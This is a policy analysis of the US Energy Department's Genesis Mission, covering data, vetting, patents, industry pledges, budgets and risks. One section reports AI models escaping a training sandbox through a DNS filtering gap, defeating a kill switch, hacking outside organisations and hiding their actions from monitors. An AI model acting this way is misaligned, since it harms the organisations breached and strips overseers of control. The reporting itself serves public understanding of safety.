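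DOE does not hold all the data it wants. CSIS noted that outside scientists who use DOE's instruments often keep the results at their universities, and that many large projects store data with partners abroad. The department can ask for copies, but it also needs legal agreements and considerable trust, which an executive order cannot supply.

Nine months after the AEI talk, Gil said in an interview with Wilkinson (2026), *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, that "there's a huge amount of effort that is still required" to make existing datasets AI-ready. The surrogates and agents he described at AEI depend on this work, which is one of the least automated parts of the programme.

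### Vetting users and separating restricted material

The order left open who could use the platform, but DOE has since decided this for the first teams. Scientists do not have to be US citizens or permanent residents, but they need the legal right to do the work. In April the department also allowed foreign institutions to join teams, but not lead them, if they had skills that no American partner could offer.

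The contract terms that followed in July were far more restrictive than the open invitation Gil gave at AEI, though they may be reasonable for a system linked to nuclear weapons laboratories. Under the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), a foreign organisation cannot receive an award or a share of one without a waiver, and teams must do the work in the United States. DOE checks the foreign connections of the scientists named on a project, continues to monitor them, and must approve any new ones before they start. If it finds a serious risk, it can remove someone, restrict access to data or end the agreement, and the team cannot appeal against the review.

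Even vetted users should not see everything, so Grisham's design divides the platform into green, yellow and red "security fabrics", presumably running from open to most sensitive. It includes language models on DOE's own machines as well as in companies' clouds, so a laboratory could keep a sensitive question in-house. Because Berkeley Lab's separate AI service is a simpler system, its *Cloud Provider Terms of Service* bars users from entering controlled government information, personal information, or material covered by confidentiality and joint research agreements with companies.

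Export controls can also restrict access within these divisions. US law can treat showing controlled technical data to a foreign national as an export, even inside an American laboratory. A foreign postdoc could therefore belong to an approved team and still be barred from some of its data.

The platform is meant to combine data from different places, which creates a further difficulty that Grisham calls the mosaic effect. Data on a factory's electricity use, deliveries and staff rotas may each be harmless, but together they could reveal when it makes a sensitive component. A collection of 1,000 datasets has 499,500 possible pairs, far too many for people to review one by one, and even more combinations of three or more.

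Agents make this worse, because many security rules assume that a person can read only so much. An agent with the same permissions could go through every file overnight and combine the information in them without being asked. Grisham lists "human vs agentic access" among the unsolved problems. A sensible precaution would be to give an agent access only to the files its task requires, even if the scientist using it can open many more. A model can also reveal what it learned in training, as CSIS warned, so a model trained on restricted data may need the same protection as the data.

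In February, Gil told FedScoop that the teams use AI to attack and defend their own systems, and had done so "from day one". Such tests can find weaknesses in the software, but they are less useful for deciding whether two unclassified datasets become sensitive when combined.

### Who owns the results

The order directs DOE to set clear policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, including for inventions that come from AI-directed experiments. DOE's sample agreements do this mostly by offering choices. Each award includes one of two sets of patent terms and either "open" or "proprietary" data terms. The partners then negotiate among themselves how to divide what they invent.

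One patent option is the standard clause for federally funded research, which usually lets a university or company keep ownership of an invention and gives the government a licence to use it. If the battery chemist finds a good coating, her university could patent it and license it to a manufacturer.

Her data and models are a different matter, because DOE's call for proposals stated that any resulting AI models, workflows and data would become part of the wider Genesis Mission, according to the EPSCoR/IDeA Foundation's *New RFA Genesis Mission Transforming Science and Energy with AI*. This is how the platform is supposed to improve with use. But a battery company might have spent years on its test results, and a shared model trained on them could help its competitors even if they never saw the results. Proprietary terms make the company more willing to join but leave less for everyone else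 to use.

AI also complicates the patent. US courts have held that only a human can be an inventor, so if an agent suggested the coating, designed the experiment and recognised the result, the university would have to show that a person contributed enough to the invention to count as its inventor. The chemist would be wise to record which ideas were hers.

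## Companies, universities and public money

Companies own most of the language models that the platform offers and much of the computing it needs. Gil said at AEI that the faster research he predicted would require access to Silicon Valley's largest AI supercomputers, Broadband Breakfast reported. By November 2026, companies had pledged about $2.5 billion, mostly in computing and access to models. Universities led most of the projects DOE had chosen by then. But Congress had turned down the mission's largest budget request, and many physicists feared that DOE was paying for the mission out of their grants.

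### What each side gives and gets

Gil's claim about supercomputers holds better for some methods than for others. The Oak Ridge fusion surrogate runs on one processor core, so a laboratory can use it without help from Silicon Valley. But agents rely on language models, and a few companies own the strongest ones. Training a large scientific model also takes many AI chips. IFP puts industry's spending on new data centres at over $100 billion, about 12 times the yearly budget of DOE's Office of Science.

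| Party | Gives | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Computing, language models, engineers | Access to DOE's data, expertise and facilities, and scientists who learn to use their products |
| National laboratories | Data, instruments, simulation programs, specialists | More computing and the newest models |
| Universities | Researchers, ideas, students | Grants, use of the platform, placements for students |

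IFP thinks this is a good trade for the public if federally funded scientists get to use private resources and learn from industry's experts. It would be a poor one if DOE simply handed over money, data or expertise. In December 2025 Anthropic wrote that it would study how its AI and human researchers worked together and use the lessons to improve its tools. Scientists would benefit from better tools, but the company could also sell them to everyone else.

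A laboratory that uses free computing credits to build its methods around one company's product will have to pay for that product or rebuild its methods when the credits run out. The platform's gateway reduces this risk by offering models from several companies.

### The first 24 agreements

Zhang reported that in December 2025 DOE announced initial agreements with 24 companies interested in collaborating. The signers of memorandums of understanding included OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, three of the six firms that Broadband Breakfast named.

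A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do and does not oblige either to spend money or deliver anything. Anthropic's announcement, for example, describes a "multi-year partnership" that could affect all 17 national laboratories, but the company only "seeks to provide" its Claude models and a team of engineers. The announcement refers to "potential future arrangements" and gives no quantity, price or date. A news report, *US Energy Department signs AI collaboration deals with Big Tech*, made the plan sound firmer by stating that Anthropic "will supply" the models.

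The binding terms come later, in contracts to buy computing or in research agreements that settle who does the work and who owns the results. The number 24 is therefore a better measure of interest in the mission than of what the mission can use. Some of the relationships were older than the mission. Lawrence Livermore already had Claude, and Anthropic had worked with NNSA, DOE's nuclear weapons agency, on software to detect dangerous nuclear questions.

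Because the agreements were loose, DOE could sign two dozen within weeks of the executive order, and it did not have to choose one supplier before it knew what its scientists needed. But such agreements give a laboratory little protection if a partner leaves or the president tells the government to drop that partner.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On Friday 27 February, two days after Gil's talk, Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology, but allowed six months to phase it out. Broadband Breakfast published its article naming Anthropic as a DOE partner the same day.

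DOE had no part in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Salem (2026) explains in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it to fire weapons without human involvement or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

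The order mattered to the Genesis Mission because the laboratories were already using Claude. According to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026), Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, and at Berkeley Lab. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and every use of the company's technology. The outcome is unclear.

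Croxton (2026) reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation.

Thirteen days after the appeals court's decision, the White House announced new company pledges to the Genesis Mission, including one from Anthropic. So Anthropic had either stayed in the mission or returned to it while the government was defending its designation of the company as a security risk. The pledge doesn't show that scientists at Livermore and Berkeley can use Claude as they did in February.

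Losing a model disrupts a laboratory's work. Suppose a team has tested a Claude-based agent on 500 chemistry problems and knows where it goes wrong. A replacement model may be just as good overall but make different mistakes, so the team has to run the tests again, even though the gateway makes it easy to switch models.

### The consortium and its $2.5 billion

DOE set up the Genesis Mission Consortium on 9 February to give outside organisations one place to find information, working groups and partners. IFP reports that members are expected to contribute computing, technical expertise or other support in return for access to DOE's data, experts and facilities. According to the Department of Energy (2026), by 22 July the consortium had 41 members from industry, philanthropy and the nonprofit sector, besides the 17 national laboratories and five NNSA sites. Gil put the number of participating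 organisations at around 70 in November.

| Date | Announced contributions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | More than $800 million | Consortium members |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 11 companies |
| November 2026 | $2.5 billion in total | Industry partners |

The July and October figures must largely overlap, because together they come to $3.2 billion. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, which together make up 71% of the October total. It also names Google and Anthropic, without amounts. Google Cloud (2026) had committed $40 million in July, in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for their models. Wilkinson mentions all six firms in Broadband Breakfast's article except Microsoft, but she names only five of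 the eleven contributors.

Most of this is in kind, so the $2.5 billion figure differs from both what it would cost the companies and what it would be worth to a scientist. Suppose a company charges $10 for an hour of computing that costs it $4 to provide. It can give away computing priced at $1 billion at a cost of $400 million. The gift costs even less if the machines would otherwise be idle, but if customers are waiting to use them, the company gives up the full $1 billion in sales.

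How much these contributions help science depends on what a project lacks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered the physics problems set by Chandra and colleagues for $2.33 each, so $200 million would pay for about 86 million attempts at problems that take an expert a day or less. Physicists have far fewer good questions ready than that. Chips are the main expense in training a large model, so Nvidia's and AMD's contributions could make a real difference there. A project that needs a technician or a furnace can't use either kind of credit to pay for one.

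### What universities asked for

In Broadband Breakfast's account of the AEI talk, the main job of universities is to teach students to use AI. The university presidents at DOE's summit a week earlier saw a larger role. Agarwal's *Research Universities, DOE Kick Off Partnership to Accelerate Science Through AI* quotes Stony Brook's president, Andrea Goldsmith, who listed research first, then education and partnerships. Farnam Jahanian of Carnegie Mellon described an aluminium alloy that his university's researchers had found using simulations and machine learning. It withstands very high temperatures and could be useful in cars and aircraft.

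More than 400 people attended the summit on 18 February. In the discussion groups, they mostly complained about institutions rather than technology. According to the Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026), they found negotiations over intellectual property and data among the slowest parts of any partnership, and they wanted standard, reusable agreements. A university that works with ten companies may now negotiate ten contracts, each with its own rules on who can publish and who owns an invention.

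They also wanted universities to change how they promote people. Young professors get tenure largely for their papers, and may get little credit for spending two years cleaning a dataset that hundreds of others will use. This is a problem for the mission, which needs a lot of AI-ready data. DOE cannot rewrite tenure rules, but it could give more weight to shared data when it awards grants.

Other suggestions included more early money from philanthropies for ideas too risky for companies, and prize contests like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Participants also criticised universities, described in one group's notes as "much too cautious".

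The summary's claim that participants "universally agreed" on some points is probably too strong. DOE staff condensed roughly 150 sets of table notes using AI tools and their own editing, and removed the names of people and institutions. The document is a good guide to which complaints came up, but not to how many people shared them.

Participants warned that partnerships fail when people form them only to satisfy a funder. That warning applies to the $293 million call for proposals that DOE opened in March, which made partnerships a condition of funding.

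### The call, the awards and the fellowship

The call offered small Phase I awards and Phase II awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Liu (2026) in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Only large teams had to include a company.

Gil told Axios that the call drew more than 5,000 proposals, about two and a half times as many as DOE's next largest call. This is good evidence that scientists wanted the money and perhaps the computing, but weaker evidence that they shared Gil's vision, because researchers whose usual grants are at risk have a strong reason to apply whether or not they share it.

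DOE chose 278 projects in July. On 8 October it added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six Phase I awards, and gave the total for the first year as 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). (The two announcements add up to 296.) If each of the 4,700 or so unsuccessful proposals took one person just two weeks to write, they took about 180 years of work in total. That is a real loss for a programme meant to make research more productive, though teams can reuse some of the ideas elsewhere.

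Universities lead 168 of the July projects, according to GovCon Wire, compared with 87 led by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by nonprofits. But Wilkinson reports that companies were the most numerous participants. A typical project seems to have a university or laboratory scientist in charge and one or more companies as partners. How much of the work those companies do will show whether the summit's warning was justified.

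The October awards average about $13 million. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin of its SPARC tokamak, meaning a detailed computer model that follows the real machine. A team led by the University of California San Diego plans to expand the database of known RNA structures to five times its current size so that AI models can learn from it. The RNA project could prove one of the more useful, because AlphaFold's success depended on a large public collection of measured protein structures, and no comparable collection exists for RNA.

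DOE announced most of the small teams' nine-month Phase I awards on 22 July, and New Jersey Institute of Technology's copy of the call gives 17 December 2026 as the deadline for them to apply for Phase II. Those teams therefore have less than five months to produce results that justify a much larger grant, which might be enough time to train a surrogate model but probably not to make and test batteries.

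DOE also announced a graduate fellowship on 8 October. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026), it will support about 100 "domestic" doctoral students who learn both AI and a scientific subject. They are to finish in four years and spend time at a national laboratory and a company. This is the clearest follow-up to Gil's remarks about universities at AEI, but it is small compared with the aim Liu reports him setting, to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI. DOE plans to spend up to $100 million on the fellowship, of which $20 million is for the 2027 fiscal year and the rest depends on Congress.

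### Twenty-six challenges

Trump's order named the fields the mission's challenges should come from, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. IFP, which supports the mission, finds that DOE drew its 26 challenges largely from research already under way at the national laboratories. For instance, the nuclear energy challenge builds on Idaho National Laboratory's digital twins of reactors, and the electricity challenge builds on grid models from the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado.

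There was a practical case for this. DOE had 60 days to submit a list, and existing projects had data, equipment and people who knew the subject. But relying on existing projects makes the mission's effect hard to judge. If Idaho's researchers design reactors faster in 2028, they might have done so without the mission.

IFP objects mainly to the number of challenges. "The Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26," it writes, and it recommends that DOE choose a handful. The budget lends this argument some support. Divided equally, $293 million comes to about $11 million per challenge, less than the largest single Phase II award. IFP notes that some organisations have put the cost of building AI into a new research area at hundreds of millions of dollars. The laboratories' regular budgets also pay for work on the challenges, so the average is higher than $11 million, but probably still too low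 for all 26 to be well funded.

Shortening the list could weaken political support, because senators would have less reason to vote for the mission if DOE dropped the challenges that matter most to their state's laboratory. IFP recognises this and suggests that all 17 laboratories compete for a shorter list, with their existing grants protected. There is also a scientific case for funding many areas, since nobody knows in advance where AI will work best. It would be sensible to run a small trial in each of 26 areas, then invest heavily in the five that went well. DOE's two phases of awards could work like this if it were willing to drop most of the areas later.

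So far the list has become longer and less clear. The call for proposals had 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges. In July the White House announced a set of at least 18, which kept several of DOE's, such as the electricity grid and autonomous laboratories, and added childhood cancer, veterans' health and the upkeep of roads and buildings. Gil now has to explain to Congress a programme that covers nuclear weapons, childhood cancer and road maintenance, though the added goals are worthwhile and other agencies bring their own data and money to them.

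### Is the $5 billion new?

The July announcement also put federal commitments to the mission at more than $5 billion, from over 15 agencies. Agencies can only commit money that Congress has given them or that they expect it to give, so the figure mostly describes how they plan to use their research budgets rather than additional funding.

Skinner, writing for SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reports that the Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million across fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. This is about 30% of the $5 billion total, and nearly nine-tenths of the Pentagon's share was for fiscal 2027, which had not begun. GovCon Wire lists $380 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF) for 20 automated laboratories.

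On the day of the announcement, the White House's senior science adviser said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If the total shrinks, spending $5 billion on AI projects must leave less for other research. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* described the $5 billion as part of an effort to move research money towards AI and individual scientists, and away from institutions such as universities.

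DOE's own first awards also combined new and existing money. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) attributes the funding to Trump's 2025 tax law and other DOE appropriations. The tax law added $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for NNSA. But IFP finds that most of the funding for the first awards and the $293 million call came from DOE's regular appropriations, including money for work the Office of Science already supported, or from the laboratories' discretionary research funds.

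### Congress and the 2027 budget

The administration's largest request was $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, which would coordinate DOE's part in the mission. Zhang (2026) explains in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that the money would support three AI supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice, and work on quantum computing. The request would have moved this money from funds that Congress gave DOE under President Biden to develop hydrogen energy.

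Wilkinson reported in November, after interviewing Gil, that both chambers of Congress had rejected the $1.2 billion request. The Senate Appropriations Committee instead drafted a ceiling of roughly $467.8 million for work related to the mission in three DOE offices. That is 39% of the request, but the request was mainly for computers and quantum technology, while the ceiling covers Genesis work more broadly. The ceiling would let DOE spend a substantial amount on the mission but stop it from taking more money from the same offices' other research.

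In late November Congress had still not passed a 2027 budget for DOE. The department and its laboratories were operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that runs out at midnight on 11 December, six days before the Phase II deadline. Extending the stopgap instead of passing a full budget would keep the laboratories open but make it hard to plan anything new, because stopgap laws usually prevent agencies from starting programmes that Congress has not yet approved.

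Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was keeping the mission from having the impact it should, and added that he didn't like complaining about it. He called the mission "a decade-long endeavor" that could not reach its ambitions "without Congress making it their own". At AEI he had said that the mission "has to scale". Nine months later, the number of partners, proposals and challenges had grown much more than the money from Congress.

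### Research cuts and diverted funds

The administration wants to double the productivity of American research, but it has also asked Congress to cut research funding. Its 2027 budget request would cut NSF by 54%, NASA's science programmes by 47% and the National Institutes of Health by 10%, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). DOE's Office of Science, which Gil oversees, would lose $1.1 billion, or 13%.

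The cuts within that office are uneven. Zhang reports that biological and environmental research would lose 54%, and its remaining environmental modelling would focus on AI and the Genesis Mission. Basic energy sciences, which covers much of the chemistry and materials research that the mission relies on, would lose 20%. Advanced computing would lose only 1%, and fusion research would grow by 7%, although the fusion division as a whole would shrink because of a large cut to ITER.

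These are requests, and Congress has often ignored them. The administration asked for a similar cut to the Office of Science the year before, but the office's budget stayed at about $8.2 billion. Even when Congress appropriates the money, scientists may not get it on time. APS News reported in the spring that NSF and NIH were awarding grants even more slowly than in 2025, when they gave out fewer than usual and cancelled thousands.

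Critics say such cuts undermine the mission's goal. Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff of the White House science office under Biden, told Liu that $300 million for the challenges was "a good thing to do", but that it could not replace NSF, which had funded decades of the research behind today's AI. Navin Girishankar of CSIS told Axios that the administration's aim of scientific leadership was hard to reconcile with four decades of decline in public spending on R&D.

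The arithmetic supports them if the aim is more science. An agency that doubles its productivity on 87% of its old budget produces 1.74 times as much as before. On 46%, which is what the request would leave NSF, it produces 0.92 times as much, so NSF could meet the mission's target of doubling productivity and still support fewer discoveries than it does now. Private R&D is far larger than NSF's budget and is growing with AI, so a defender could fairly reply that the national total might still rise. But companies do little of the basic research that NSF supports, which can take decades to become profitable.

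The pledges to the mission would also take up a larger share of smaller budgets. If NSF spent its $380 million pledge in one year, it would use about 4% of its current $8.8 billion budget, but nearly 10% of the $4.0 billion in the request.

Some critics also complain that DOE is already taking money from other research to pay for the mission. After the department announced in March that it would merge its high-energy physics and nuclear physics divisions, every physicist who spoke to ScienceInsider, the news service of the journal *Science*, expected Genesis to squeeze their programmes. The journalist Adrian Cho had reported similar fears when DOE created its AI and fusion offices. "We can't abandon the rest of science," a longtime observer of the department told him.

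The most specific claim comes from the weakest source, a company blog post titled *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI*. In it, Almeida (2026) states that nuclear physics programmes at the laboratories faced cuts of about a third in 2026 because DOE had redirected their money. Cuts of that size would be a severe loss for a small field, but the claim needs to be confirmed with DOE's spending records.

In his anniversary interview with Zhang in November, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. He and his critics may partly disagree about what counts as diverting funds. Suppose DOE ends a $1 million grant for a nuclear physics experiment and awards $1 million for an AI model trained on nuclear physics data. Gil could say that the money stayed in nuclear physics, while the experimenter who lost the grant would say that it went to Genesis.

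IFP found that the mission relies mostly on regular appropriations, so it probably displaces some other research, though part of that money supports AI projects that the Office of Science would have funded anyway. DOE could settle much of the dispute by publishing what it spent in each field on experiments, theory, equipment and AI before and after November 2025. Figures on how many graduate students each field supported would also help, because losing students is harder to reverse than putting off a computing purchase for a year. Students who leave physics for lack of a grant seldom return.

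## Concerns about risk and the race with China

Some people object to the Genesis Mission for reasons that more money would not fix. At AEI, Gil acknowledged that many people in the field worry about scaling AI systems so quickly. His reply is a fair answer to someone who doubts that AI is useful, but it hardly addresses the fear that AI is dangerous. A better defence of the mission is that a government learns to test these systems by building and using them. His other reason for speed, competition with China, is a stronger argument for building the platform than for skipping precautions.

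### Gil's reply to the critics

Written out as an argument, the reply that Broadband Breakfast reported runs:

1. AI will help produce an advance in fusion or quantum computing that everyone can see.
2. People who worry about AI will see it and change their minds.
3. Younger scientists, who are used to AI, will worry less.
4. Therefore the worry is no reason to slow down.

The premises predict events and opinions, and people can stop worrying about a danger that still exists. To reach his conclusion, Gil also has to assume that the critics worry because they underestimate the benefits. That may be true of a physicist who thinks chatbots are a fad. But someone who fears AI agents because they are so capable would learn from a fusion breakthrough that the agents are even more capable than expected.

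The prediction about opinion has not held up well so far. AI became much more capable in the months after the talk, and concern grew too. Familiarity with the technology evidently did not reassure some people in the tech industry. B360 Nepal's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack* reports that more than 1,000 tech industry employees signed a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown.

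A successful demonstration would still be some evidence about safety. Under the statistical "rule of three", if n independent trials pass without an accident, we can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below 3/n. If all 297 of the mission's projects finished without a serious accident, the rate would probably be below about 1% per project. That is reassuring for a small programme, but at a 1% rate, 30,000 projects could produce 300 serious accidents. The rule also assumes that later projects resemble earlier ones, which is doubtful when the models change every few months.

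Gil's demonstration has not happened yet. *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), a Department of Energy (DOE) fact sheet for the first anniversary, lists projects, partners, a new supercomputer called Lux, and 33 challenges, up from 26. It highlights Brookhaven's GridFM 2.0, which "will" simulate up to a billion electricity grid scenarios in 24 hours. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) describes an effort DOE launched in October to develop fault-tolerant quantum computers, which could keep calculating correctly despite errors in their parts. These are reasonable things to have after a year, but a sceptic would want results.

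### Misuse in biology, chemistry and nuclear work

Sokhansanj and Arnold warned that the platform's combination of data, models and automated laboratories, which could speed up drug development, could also make it easier to enhance a dangerous pathogen.

AI models can already answer many practical questions about virology. Götting and colleagues (2025), in *Virology Capabilities Test*, asked questions about problems that come up in laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3, which is now well out of date, scored 44%.

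Specialised models can also design organisms. In September 2025 a team from Stanford and the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, reported using one to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 worked. These viruses do not infect people, and the model's developers had left human viruses out of its training data. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists a synthetic virus that Stanford researchers made with AI among the developments forcing companies to rethink their safety assumptions.

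Making a weapon takes practical skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. About 5% of the group with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. This is good evidence that the models of the time did not give beginners the skills of a virologist. It is less reassuring about a platform that has much better models and uses robots for the manual work.

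An earlier warning came from chemistry in 2022, when Urbina and colleagues reversed the safety setting of a drug-design model so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It suggested 40,000 in under six hours, including known nerve agents. The researchers did not make any of them.

Trump's order includes general vetting and access controls but no rules specifically for dangerous biology. An earlier order from May 2025 had directed the White House science office to revise the screening of synthetic DNA orders and replace a withdrawn policy on research that people could misuse. Sokhansanj and Arnold found in December that the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Agriculture had banned funding for gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, but that several of the other changes were unfinished. They also asked what would happen when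 a private scientist combined a federal AI model with laboratory work that the government did not fund, a question that vetting the scientist's access to the model would not settle.

The laboratories have gone further in nuclear work. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the software it built with NNSA to detect dangerous nuclear questions was 96% accurate in early tests. The software helps stop outsiders from misusing a chatbot, but it would do less to reduce the risk from a scientific model that had learned something sensitive from restricted data. CSIS found that the order recognises the tension between security and openness but "provides no governance framework" for it.

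### Agents that exceed their limits

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model got out of the restricted environment where the company was training it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI's kill switch failed.

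OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company contained the incident and then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and led the company to a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that attackers could have used to run their own code on other people's systems.

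During tests earlier in the summer, OpenAI's agents also hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and researchers later discovered that agents had built their own message board. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during testing. The company paused some training for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

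The incidents make it hard to call this worry speculative. They also show that companies can find and repair such flaws, though sometimes with outside help. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

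OpenAI and Anthropic are partners in the mission, and Gil wants agents to work across many laboratories' computers, data and instruments. After September, by contrast, OpenAI cut off its frontier training from the live internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Gil's design doesn't require giving agents access to the open internet, and DOE can limit each agent to the machines it needs. But every connection is another place where a filter could fail. If each of 50 connections independently had a 1% chance of a gap that an agent could exploit, the chance of at least one gap would be about 40%.

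The order's security rules mostly concern people, data and ordinary cybersecurity. The order does not require DOE to test whether agents stay within their limits. It lists publications, partnerships and student participation among the subjects of the annual report to the president, but not incidents or safety tests.

DOE has done more than the order requires. In July it released Stormbreaker, a testbed it developed with Lawrence Livermore for testing language models and agents in power systems and the computers that control industrial equipment (Department of Energy, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026). Stormbreaker extends an earlier testbed, Mjölnir, where users can upload a model and attack it. ExecutiveGov, which connects the work to Genesis, reports that Mjölnir measures how likely the model is to behave unsafely or expose sensitive data. These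 tests are useful to an electricity company choosing a product, but a model that looks for a way to escape during training, before anyone has chosen to use it, needs a different kind of test.

### Results that nobody can explain or check

At SCSP's summit in July, panellists said people might not understand the discoveries AI makes for them. Bajraktari reports a warning from the same session that the institutions responsible for explainability are eroding just as the need for them grows.

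Scientists can often manage without an explanation. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and doctors could see that it worked, though John Vane did not discover how it relieves pain until 1971. An explanation matters more when conditions change. If the battery chemist knows why a coating protects the electrolyte, she can make a good guess about how it will behave at a higher temperature. Otherwise, she has to test it again.

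Unchecked results are a more immediate problem, as the dispute over the A-Lab's materials showed. Checking would also become a bottleneck if Gil's prediction came true. For example, if a laboratory produces ten results a year and each takes a scientist a day to check, a hundred times the output would take 1,000 working days a year to check. That is more than four scientists working full time. Software can do some of the checking, as it does in mathematics, but it can probably do the least in the laboratory sciences.

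Gil's faith in scientists who are "native" to AI looks less reassuring here. In *AI-Driven Science and the Genesis Mission*, Jeannot (2026), of the French computing institute Inria, compares the change to industrialisation, when craft skills disappeared within a generation. Scientific intuition and mentorship could disappear in the same way. A student who has never analysed an X-ray pattern without AI might be comfortable with the technology but bad at noticing its mistakes. DOE's new graduate fellowship, which trains students in both AI and a scientific subject, is a sensible but small precaution.

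The order calls for DOE to track where the mission's first data and models came from and what people did to them. At the SCSP summit, Nathan Frey of Anthropic argued for a similar chain of custody for results. Such records let people retrace an error, but someone still has to repeat the work. DOE promises on its website that the platform will produce "trustworthy scientific output", and it could support that promise by paying for replications. Five per cent of the $293 million call would have provided nearly $15 million for them.

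### Learning to test AI by using it

The best case for Gil's approach is that a government that builds and uses its own AI systems employs people who can find flaws in AI products themselves, while one that only buys finished products has to rely on the sellers to tell it about them. The account of his AEI talk does not include this argument, but he came close to making it in June, when he told Axios that the government should be "much more proactive" about AI and help to shape new technologies before a crisis or a Chinese advantage forces it to respond.

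The national laboratories have advantages over companies in evaluating AI models. A company's safety team can't write a realistic test about nuclear weapons if the relevant facts are secret, and it usually can't judge the answers. The laboratories also have equipment for testing whether a model's advice works in practice. In 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced a partnership to study how far advanced models could help with real biological tasks. The laboratories can also compare several companies' models without having one of their own to sell. Bajraktari says that no company can do this evaluation for itself and that no university currently has the resources to do it at scale.

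By May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI works with a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which includes DOE and ten of its laboratories. The tests focus on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, according to DeepLearning.AI's *US to evaluate upcoming models*. The administration did not disclose the details of its agreements with companies or what it would do if a model performed badly, the article adds, so the public does not know whether the tests changed anything.

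A critic could point out that this work did not need the Genesis Mission. The task force was formed in November 2024, a year before Trump's order, and the Los Alamos partnership began even earlier. Gil could reply that running agents in hundreds of real projects will reveal failures that a short test misses. That seems right, provided that DOE records the failures and shares them.

DOE also has a conflict of interest. One of its predecessors, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Today DOE promotes AI for science and has accepted $2.5 billion in pledges from industry, including from companies whose models its laboratories help evaluate. It helps that CAISI is in another department, although CAISI is also the industry's main contact in the government.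 Publishing more of the evaluation results would also help.

All this is a strong reason to involve the laboratories and let their scientists use advanced AI, but a much weaker reason to scale quickly, because people need time to learn from what they test.

### How close China is

Gil's case for moving fast depends on China being close behind or already ahead. CSIS supports him on science in general, finding that China is matching the United States, and in some areas outpacing it, in publications, research facilities, training and AI-enabled discovery platforms. China is also advancing in battery chemistry, nuclear energy and quantum computing, which all matter to DOE.

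China has a programme much like the Genesis Mission. In August 2025, three months before Trump's order, its State Council published a plan called "AI Plus" that put science and technology first among six areas for action. It called for scientific foundation models, shared scientific datasets and the use of AI to upgrade major research facilities.

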